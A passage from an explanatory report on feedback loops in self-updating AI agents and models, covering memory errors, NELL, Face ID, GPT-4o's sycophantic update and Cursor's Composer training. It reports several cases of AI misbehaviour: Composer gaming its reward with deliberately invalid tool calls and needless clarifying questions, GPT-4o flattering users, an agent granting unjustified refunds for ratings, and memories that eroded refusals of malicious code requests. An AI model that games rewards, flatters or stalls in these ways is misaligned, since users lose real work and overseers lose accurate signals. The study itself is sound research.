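An engineer then notices the false lesson and deletes it, but the logs of the three tasks remain. In each log, the tests pass just after the agent clears the cache, so the agent writes the same rule again when it next searches its logs for lessons. On the day of a big sale, the tests fail again. The agent clears the cache, and the site stops responding because it has to rebuild thousands of pages at once.

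Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process "error reproduction". They looked for it in agents that did household, shopping and science tasks in text-based simulations. They marked a lesson as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from the logs of tasks that had used a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it, because hard tasks could make both the old and new lessons look bad.

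Agents that wrote guidance for one task, then discarded it and kept only the logs, succeeded more often than agents that saved their lessons in all four comparisons. The largest gain was from 27% to 55%, and the smallest was from 93% to 96%. The logs can still carry an error forward, as in the cache example, but the agent has to infer the rule again each time.

### Which experiences to store

Logs can mislead an agent even if it never turns them into rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the record of the new task becomes a second example of it.

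The experiments used three agents, mostly running on the model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents did correctly under four rules for adding new examples.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
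|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The last rule represents a person who checks every result, which few users would do thousands of times. The language model was a much less reliable judge. It helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent did better with no new memories than with the ones the model approved.

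To test whether errors build up, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving agent that retrieved the same examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's own. When the original agent stored everything, or everything the language model approved, it fell steadily further behind the error-free version. When it stored only accurate results, it caught up. The two versions differed only in the errors in their examples, so this is strong evidence that stored errors compound.

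Whether deleting memories helps also depends on the judge. Accuracy on health records rose from 38.9% to 42.7% when the researchers used correct answers to find and remove unhelpful memories. When a language model chose which memories to remove, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Many agents save space by rewriting their lessons as new experience arrives. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, revising the lessons after each one. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only about 53% of the puzzles when using its lessons. When it wrote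 its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

Since the solutions were correct, the rewriting must have caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, "clear the cache if a page is out of date" might become "clear the cache". As with the dialect word lost from model-written text, later rewrites cannot restore a dropped condition unless the original record survives.

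Stronger models were also affected. In another test, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memories. The table gives their accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, as the image classifiers did on long streams. But Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better at the end with its memory than without it.

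The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that had an accuracy of 66.7% when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. In the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

Summarizing memories can distort them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's mild preference that grows stronger with each rewrite until the agent does something the user did not want. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that repeated summaries leave a generic version of events that fails in unusual cases. Both examples are plausible, but neither is a measured result.

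### When memory helps

Memory still tends to improve an agent's work. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays, and every model scored higher with each kind of memory than with none. However, adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Even in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents that stored lessons succeeded in 49% of tasks on average and agents that stored logs in 53.5%, compared with about 41% for a standard agent with no memory between tasks.

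Wang and colleagues also measured the immediate effect of good and bad lessons by planting them. Of 30 tasks that involved using apps, an agent completed 7 with no lessons, 12 with useful ones and 6 with false ones. Thirty tasks are too few to show how much harm false lessons do, and the agent had no chance to build on them.

A correct lesson can still lower an agent's performance when the agent applies it to the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studied an agent that repaired code and stored a skill only after it had passed a practical test. When the agent used each skill only for the family of tasks it came from, its average score was 5.5 points higher than with a memory that never changed. When it used all its skills for every task, it scored slightly lower than with the unchanging memory.

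Researchers can now measure such effects in several ways. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks for agents that learn from earlier tasks. One of them, AgentCL, gives agents controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning problems.

### Safety after an agent builds its own memory

Reusing memories can improve an agent's work but also make the agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls unintended harmful changes in agents that update themselves "misevolution". The researchers tested SE-Agent, a coding agent, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 ordinary programming problems and drew strategies from its own attempts. When the researchers then asked the model for malicious code, adding these strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests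 that produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining responses counted as neither refusals nor harmful code.

The agent produced these memories itself during harmless work, but they came with an instruction to use them to complete the current task, which may have discouraged refusals. When the researchers told the model to treat the memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. The memories stayed fixed during the safety test, so the drop in refusals was a side effect of stored experience, not a self-reinforcing error.

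The customer-service experiment did contain a loop. In each of 100 rounds, a model played a customer with a request, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B chose an action such as a refund or an explanation, and an evaluator scored the reply. The agent stored the score, and in later rounds it could see how often each action had succeeded. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests.

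The agent's safety held steady until round 60, then suddenly fell. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating. From that one result, it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

This is a clear example of an agent coming to rely on a false lesson, but it comes from one scenario with only ten test requests. It is also uncertain how the ratings worked, because the only evaluator instructions in the paper's appendix are for a different scenario, in which a customer gives high scores only to a seller who lies about a drone.

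Shao and colleagues also tested changes to weights, tools and workflows, but those results are not evidence about memory. Models that trained on tasks they had generated became less safe. Agents that built a tool for one task and could reuse it in a more sensitive one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. After a program reorganised a coding agent's steps to improve its performance, the agent refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%.

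### Memories that experimenters planted

Most of the alarming figures about memory come from tests in which researchers wrote the agent's history. Shao and colleagues built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one of the medical cases, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average across the seven models tested, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the planted histories, compared with none without them.

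In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on 11 newer models. Some researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent. The researchers supplied the lists of experiences for the 40 cases, although the paper describes the agents as filling their own memories. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses.

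| Scenario | Without the memories | With the memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

In sales, nearly half the responses were unsafe before the models saw any memories, so memory explains only part of the unsafe rate there. The models also differed widely. With memories, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, with or without memories. A reminder to be careful with memories had mixed results. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but made no difference in customer service, and two other models became less safe in sales.

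These cases test how a model reacts to a misleading history, not how an agent would come to have one. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a feedback loop by combining planted memories with the agent's own. It has 108 cases in which the agent answers questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 in which it uses tools such as email. Each case starts with a mixture of sound and misleading memories. The agent then receives three related requests, and each response is added to its memory before the next request. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses for nine models.

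| Type of case | Biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | No | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Questions | Yes | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Tool use | No | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Tool use | Yes | 75 | 86 | 90 |

Storing their own answers did not by itself make the agents less safe when answering questions. Unsafe behavior did rise over the three requests in tool use, but probably because the later requests were harder. Xie and colleagues also ran the requests without any memory, and the two Qwen models they tested this way showed a similar rise. The fairest comparison is therefore between runs with and without biased feedback in the same round. By round 3, the feedback had raised the rate of unsafe behavior by about 10 percentage points for questions and 6 for tool use.

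The planted memories themselves did more harm than that in the question cases. In round 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of the questions without memory and 67% with it. When the model had web search and a tool for correcting its memories, the figure fell to 19%.

### How notes differ from weights

Notes are easier to monitor than weights because people can read a note, see when the agent wrote it and delete it. The engineer in the example found the cache rule by reading it, which would have been impossible if an update had put the same habit into the model's weights. Deleting the note doesn't fully remove its effects, though, unless the engineer also removes or corrects the logs it influenced.

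A false note can also act faster than a false label. One bad batch barely changes CoTTA's averaged teacher, but a note has its full effect the first time the agent retrieves it. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps when models trained on their own tasks, but the customer-service agent changed within ten rounds. Many unrelated errors in a weight update can also partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found with wrong votes, but if an agent retrieves a single false note, there may be nothing to offset it. Agents that keep notes and also change their weights during a task could have both kinds of error.

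An agent that retrieves notes by similarity uses the cache rule only when tests fail, so any harm from the rule may be limited to those cases. The harm can spread to every task if the agent instead reads the same file of notes before each one.

Notes are also easy to copy, even between models with different weights. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to three other models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before on all three models, and the success rate on the weakest model fell from 53% to 33%. The forum contained many posts about security, which probably explains the improvement. A false lesson could spread in the same way, and deleting the original would not remove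 the copies.

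## What has happened in products that keep updating?

Most of the loops described so far ran in experiments, where the researchers knew the right answers. The four systems in the table ran on real web pages or with real users. The first was a university research project, and the others are commercial products. Most of what the public knows about them comes from their developers, who decide which faults to report.

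| System | What changes | How often | What supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), from 2010 | A store of facts and the programs that extract them | About once a day at first | Facts it has already accepted, plus some human corrections |
| Face ID, from 2017 | The face data stored on a phone | After some unlocks | Its own successful matches, or a passcode after a near miss |
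| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | The model's weights | Five major updates in about a year | Several rewards, which came to include users' ratings |
| Composer, 2026 | The model's weights | As often as every five hours | Users' responses to its work |

NELL learned mainly from its own judgments, as Face ID does when it updates after a successful match. GPT-4o and Composer learned partly from human approval, so they could also learn bad behavior that people liked or tolerated.

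### A program that trained on its own reading

Carnegie Mellon University started NELL in January 2010. The program extracted facts from web pages, then used them to improve its reading. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

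Four components then proposed new facts. One learned phrases that signal a category (a name after "mayor of" is probably a city), one searched lists and tables, one looked at the form of the words, and one inferred facts from those already in the store. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. It then retrained the components on everything it had accepted. The accepted facts were therefore pseudo-labels, and this early version never removed a fact once it had accepted it.

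NELL accepted 242,453 facts in 66 rounds. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 facts from each third of the run. An estimated 90% of newly accepted facts were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last.

Some of this decline would have happened without a feedback loop, because NELL found the easiest facts first. But Carlson and colleagues also found mistakes that led to more mistakes. NELL had correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good. From sentences about web browsers, one component then learned to treat the phrase "are enabled in" as a sign that the words before it named a baked good. It therefore proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store on a computer, as a baked good. Another component had learned to classify phrases ending in "cookies" as baked goods, so it classified "persistent cookies" the same way.

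The design relied on such agreement. If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Here both had learned from the same entry, so the second component's answer added little evidence.

NELL also had consistency rules that barred it from putting a name into two categories the researchers had declared incompatible, or from using the wrong types of things in a relation. These rules catch an error only if it contradicts something NELL has already stored, and they did not stop NELL from filling its list of card games with phrases from casino spam. It accepted 2,472 "card games" in the last third of the run, and none of the 25 that the judges checked was correct. Accuracy stayed above 90% in many other categories.

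During those 67 days, people did little except approve or reject the inference rules that NELL proposed, which took a few minutes every ten rounds. They later did much more. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) followed the program to November 2014, by which time it could also remove old entries. Researchers, and later visitors to its website, had given it 85,088 corrections, most of them from the researchers in the early years. The store then held about 89 million entries, or roughly a thousand for every correction.

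To measure progress, Mitchell and colleagues took snapshots of the store from ten points in NELL's history, retrained the program from each, and had every version read the same web pages. For each of 31 categories and relations, they checked the ten new facts in which each version was most confident. Precision rose gradually to 85%. The earlier figure of 57% came from a random sample of accepted facts rather than the most confident ones, so the rise to 85% doesn't mean that NELL had recovered.

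The rise was also uneven. Precision was fairly high at round 166, then lower from round 261 to round 731. People made 31% of all their corrections in the 67 rounds up to round 166, which Mitchell and colleagues think caused a temporary gain in precision. That suggests the corrections were keeping errors down, but they may not explain the later improvement, since the researchers also kept adding new kinds of learning task.

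Some errors survived for years. NELL had concluded that phrases ending in "layer" were positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program learning alone can at best check whether its conclusions are consistent, not whether they are correct. The same limit applies to rewards based on majority vote.

### When a phone updates its record of a face

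Apple's Face ID unlocks a phone by comparing the face in front of it with stored mathematical representations of the owner's face. Faces change, so the stored data must change too. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways this happens.

After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough and use it for a limited number of later matches. Nothing outside the system confirms whose face it was. If a match fails but comes close, and the user enters the passcode straight away, Face ID captures the face again and adds the result to its data. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of someone who has shaved off a full beard.

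The passcode is an outside signal because it does not depend on how well the faces match, but it proves only that the person knows the code. Suppose Ana has told her sister Marta the passcode. Marta looks at the phone, narrowly fails to match, and types the code. By Apple's description, Face ID can then add Marta's face to Ana's data and may recognise Marta the next time.

A mistake of this kind need not be permanent, because Face ID discards the added data after a finite number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it. The user can also delete everything with a reset. NELL's early version had no such expiry. Apple does not say how many matches the limit allows, or whether a match that relies on added data can itself add more. If it can, an error might persist after the data that introduced it has been discarded.

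Soon after Face ID appeared, Fortune (2017) reported that a ten-year-old boy, Ammar Malik, could unlock his mother's iPhone X. MacRumors (2017) reasoned that Face ID had not learned the boy's face, because nobody had entered a passcode. If so, his first success was an ordinary false match, which Apple says is more likely among children under 13 and similar-looking siblings. But Face ID can also update after a successful match, without a passcode, so it could have kept a representation of the boy's face after that first success and used it for later matches. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the face data never leave the phone.

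### Ratings that rewarded flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

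That can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.64. If the main signal's share falls to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

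The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and those ratings were also one of the new training rewards. If people tend to rate flattering answers highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the test and the reward. The expert testers' impressions depended less on the training signal, and they conflicted with the test result.

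OpenAI recognised the problem after watching how people used the new version for two days. It first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, and then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

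OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account a few days later added that changes to memory and fresher data may have contributed. Neither statement gives measurements that separate the effect of user ratings from the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The episode also involved only one update. It is good evidence that training on users' approval can produce flattery, but not that flattery grows from one round of training to the next. Flattery could have grown this way if OpenAI had left the update in place and trained the next model on users' ratings of the flattering answers.

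### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a program for writing software, and Composer is its model for carrying out coding tasks. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company had updated Composer from its use by customers. Each cycle had four steps:

1. Cursor collected billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turned the users' responses into rewards.
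2. It adjusted the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It ran the new version through a set of tests to look for serious declines.
4. If the results were good, it released the new version to users.

Each cycle took about five hours. The speed mattered because training works best on data from the version that Cursor is updating, and older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

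In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margin of error. The first two measures are also a weak test of whether the code was better, because they depend on how users respond, and Composer was trained on that kind of evidence.

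It is unclear how widely Cursor used this method. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum from late April, a user suspected that the five-hourly updates had made the next version, Composer 2, worse. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that Composer 2 did not change from day to day and attributed the user's problems to a bug, a usage limit and an overly long conversation.

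Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

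The second was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

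An earlier Cursor model shows the arithmetic behind both tricks. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types, and Cursor updated it every 1.5 to 2 hours from the suggestions that users accepted or rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

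0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%, which is what Cursor wanted for Tab. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Composer is different because the user has asked for the work. With the same numbers, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, so any way of scoring zero is better than trying. Broken calls and unnecessary questions both scored zero. Composer's actual reward was more complicated, but it also let the model avoid a penalty by not attempting the task.

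### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want the work done. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model, and every attempt to cheat shows developers a problem to fix.

The argument depends on that "if", and the condition failed in both of Cursor's examples. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance could not affect the training. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Users' reactions did not correct the model through the reward in either case, and people at Cursor had to find the fault and rewrite the rule.

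Monitoring also catches odd behaviour in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model, while training in simulated sessions, began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. The company noticed such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

Training on real use has a clear advantage over training in simulation. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Training on real sessions removes the difference between training and use. It also includes requests and complaints that the designers of a simulation might not have imagined.

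But users expose only the faults that they notice and dislike. Many users liked the flattering GPT-4o, at least at first. Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a user who accepted code with a hidden bug would have rewarded Composer before the bug caused any trouble.

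## Does the loop collapse or settle on a wrong answer?

A self-updating system that has picked up an error can go on to any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What further updating does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Shrinks the error until the system is right | A platform's forecast of 30 minutes for a video falls back towards 10 |
| Collapse | Leaves the system giving one or a few outputs whatever the input | A language model answers 0 to every science question |
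| Stable wrong answer | Leaves the mistake in place, though the system still responds to its input | A platform keeps ranking the weaker of two videos first |
| Continuing drift | Moves the system without ever settling it | The mean of a bell curve wanders as each generation refits the curve to its own samples |

The first three end at or near a fixed point. A fixed point is stable if small deviations from it shrink, and unstable if they grow. A system will rarely rest at an unstable fixed point, but such a point can mark the boundary between starting states that lead to different outcomes.

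### A loop with one question

Take an invented model that answers a single question. It gives the right answer with probability p and one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Each round of sharpening squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

S(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Left alone, the model becomes certain of whichever answer starts ahead. The boundary is at 0.5, where the feedback factor is 2, so a lead of one percentage point grows to about two. Majority-vote rewards follow a different formula but also favour the answer already ahead.

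Now let a share w of each update come from verified answers, which are always right:

p′ = w + (1 − w) × S(p).

| Round | No outside signal, start 0.55 | No outside signal, start 0.45 | w = 0.10, start 0.45 | w = 0.10, start 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

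With w = 0.10, the model that starts at 0.45 recovers, but the one that starts at 0.40 does not. Certainty of the right answer, p = 1, is always a fixed point. Any others solve

2p² − (1 + w)p + w = 0,

which for w = 0.10 gives about 0.435 and 0.115. The feedback factor is about 1.7 at 0.435, which is the new boundary, and about 0.3 at 0.115, which is a stable wrong answer. A tenth of the training signal is correct in every round, and sharpening cancels it every time.

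As w increases, these two fixed points move towards each other until they meet at w = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. Above that value neither exists, so the model reaches the right answer from any starting point. Recovery is slow just above the threshold. At w = 0.18, a model that begins certain of the wrong answer needs 21 rounds to give the right one more than half the time, but at w = 0.30 it needs three. The outside signal doesn't have to stay above the threshold. A single round with w = 0.43 would lift the model from 0.115 over the boundary, and w = 0.10 would then be enough to bring it to the right answer. The 0.17 threshold is specific to this formula, and gentler sharpening would lower it.

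A linear loop has no such threshold. If the model copies its own probabilities instead of sharpening them, S(p) becomes p, and the error 1 − p shrinks by the factor 1 − w in every round. At w = 0.01, the error halves about every 69 rounds, wherever it starts. Any constant positive share w drives the error toward zero, which is why a small stable signal could prevail in the linear watch-time equation. Hardt also proves that two copies of such a loop with different starting models become steadily more alike if the feedback factor stays below some constant less than 1, even if the environment keeps changing. In the sharpening loop with w = 0.10, copies that start at 0.43 and 0.44 move apart and end at 0.115 and 1.

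The sharpening loop has a boundary because the direction of its push depends on which answer is ahead. A fixed checker behaves differently, even if it makes many mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker and found that the result depends on one number:

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded.

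J is the share of correct answers that a test passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If J is positive, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, provided the model gives the right answer at least occasionally. If J is negative, wrong answers become dominant, and if J is zero, training has no systematic direction. A test that passes 70% of correct programs and 60% of faulty ones has a J of 0.1, so it eliminates wrong answers as a perfect test would, but more slowly. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

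A majority vote has a J of 1 while the right answer leads, but J turns negative once a wrong answer leads, because the vote then rewards that answer and no right ones. The result for fixed checkers also assumes that the checker is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. If one kind of faulty program always passed the test and correct programs passed 70% of the time, training would favour the faulty kind, although J might still be positive overall.

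### Copying the data or choosing the likeliest answer

If a model trains on its own outputs and always outputs the answer it rates most likely, its training data shifts further toward those answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", so a model that always picks the most likely label labels every new photograph "nurse". If people post these labels online and 80% of the next batch of training data comes from the model, about 93% of that batch is labeled "nurse". If the model instead samples labels in proportion to their probability, it labels two thirds of the photographs "nurse", and the balance of the data stays the same on average.

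Sampling lowers accuracy, from about 67% for the model that always says "nurse" to about 56% (4/9 + 1/9) for the one that samples. A developer who judges each version only by its accuracy would therefore choose the model that always says "nurse", which distorts the next dataset. Sampling also doesn't correct an existing bias, and chance can still remove rare answers, as it removed the dialect word.

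Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the total bias that such a loop can add. If each round brings m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the bias never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ,

where δ is the most by which a newly trained model's outputs can be more biased than its training data. With 80% of the new labels from the model, the first factor is 5, so a δ of 2 percentage points can grow to at most 10. The limit assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

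Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly followed this pattern. An image classifier trained on a set in which half the pictures were dogs behaved much like a sampler. With 80% model-made labels, its share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. A second system labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories they examined, about 70% of the people were women, but the initial model already answered "female" 90% of the time. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and to 95% even when people supplied half of the new labels.

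How far the language model GPT-2 small drifted during retraining depended on how it generated text. Taori and Hashimoto had it complete sentences and retrained it for 13 rounds, with 80% of the new text coming from the model. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive writing. With a method close to proportional sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the estimated limit. Beam search also lowered the share of toxic text from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the original human text was toxic. Feedback can amplify a model's departure from its data in either direction, including a desirable one such as lower toxicity.

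*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) shows the same distinction mathematically in the long-run behaviour of a model that adds its outputs to a growing dataset and keeps relearning the frequencies in it. The result depends on temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Below 1, likely outputs become more likely, and the model usually ends up producing only one or a few. The squaring step S(p) is sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Above 1, all outputs approach equal probability, which loses the original information just as thoroughly. At exactly 1, the frequencies only drift, but a slight bias can make the outcome worse.

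In Marchi and colleagues' analysis, adding a limited amount of outside data in each round does not change these outcomes, much as w = 0.10 did not remove the stable wrong answer. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) finds that outside data or built-in prior assumptions may prevent collapse in a broad family of simple statistical models, so the amount of outside data evidently matters.

Keeping old data makes the process very slow. With the squaring step in Marchi and colleagues' equation and no random variation, the dataset has to grow about 22-fold before the leading answer's share rises from 55% to 90%. If each round replaced the data, four rounds would be enough. This may partly explain why adding new data to old looked so safe in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language-model experiments, where the dataset grew only about fivefold.

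### An early race between two answers

In the invented model, a question that starts just above the boundary always ends at the right answer. Real training samples only a few answers at each step, so chance can push a question across the boundary. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens when a model trains on majority votes and two answers start with similar probabilities. Their example is a multiple-choice question with ten options, two of them nearly tied, and eight samples per vote. The answer that starts slightly behind wins in 30% of simulated runs. In most runs, the lead changes for the last time long before either answer becomes nearly certain.

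If every answer has its own adjustable score, the law is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > g / (σ√η)).

Here g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the size of each training step, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The runner-up has a 30% chance of winning when the gap is about 0.52 times σ√η. If the steps are a quarter as large, σ√η halves, and the runner-up's chance falls to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the result more predictable, but they also make a wrong answer more likely to win if it starts in the lead.

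Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the groups of questions they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer overtook that answer on any of them.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers an unlikely answer can also lower one of the two leaders. This moves the boundary away from the tie, so the runner-up can become the favourite. A version of the law that ignored this effect predicted outcomes badly, and Hwang and colleagues had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40 to make it fit. When they included the effect, forecasts computed before training beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Questions trained together also influence one another. In groups of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing.

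These experiments used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token, one of ten letters. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the law holds for free-form answers and long chains of reasoning. The law does not cover the case where a model reasons at length and can reach the same wrong result by many routes.

### Wrong answers behind a rising average

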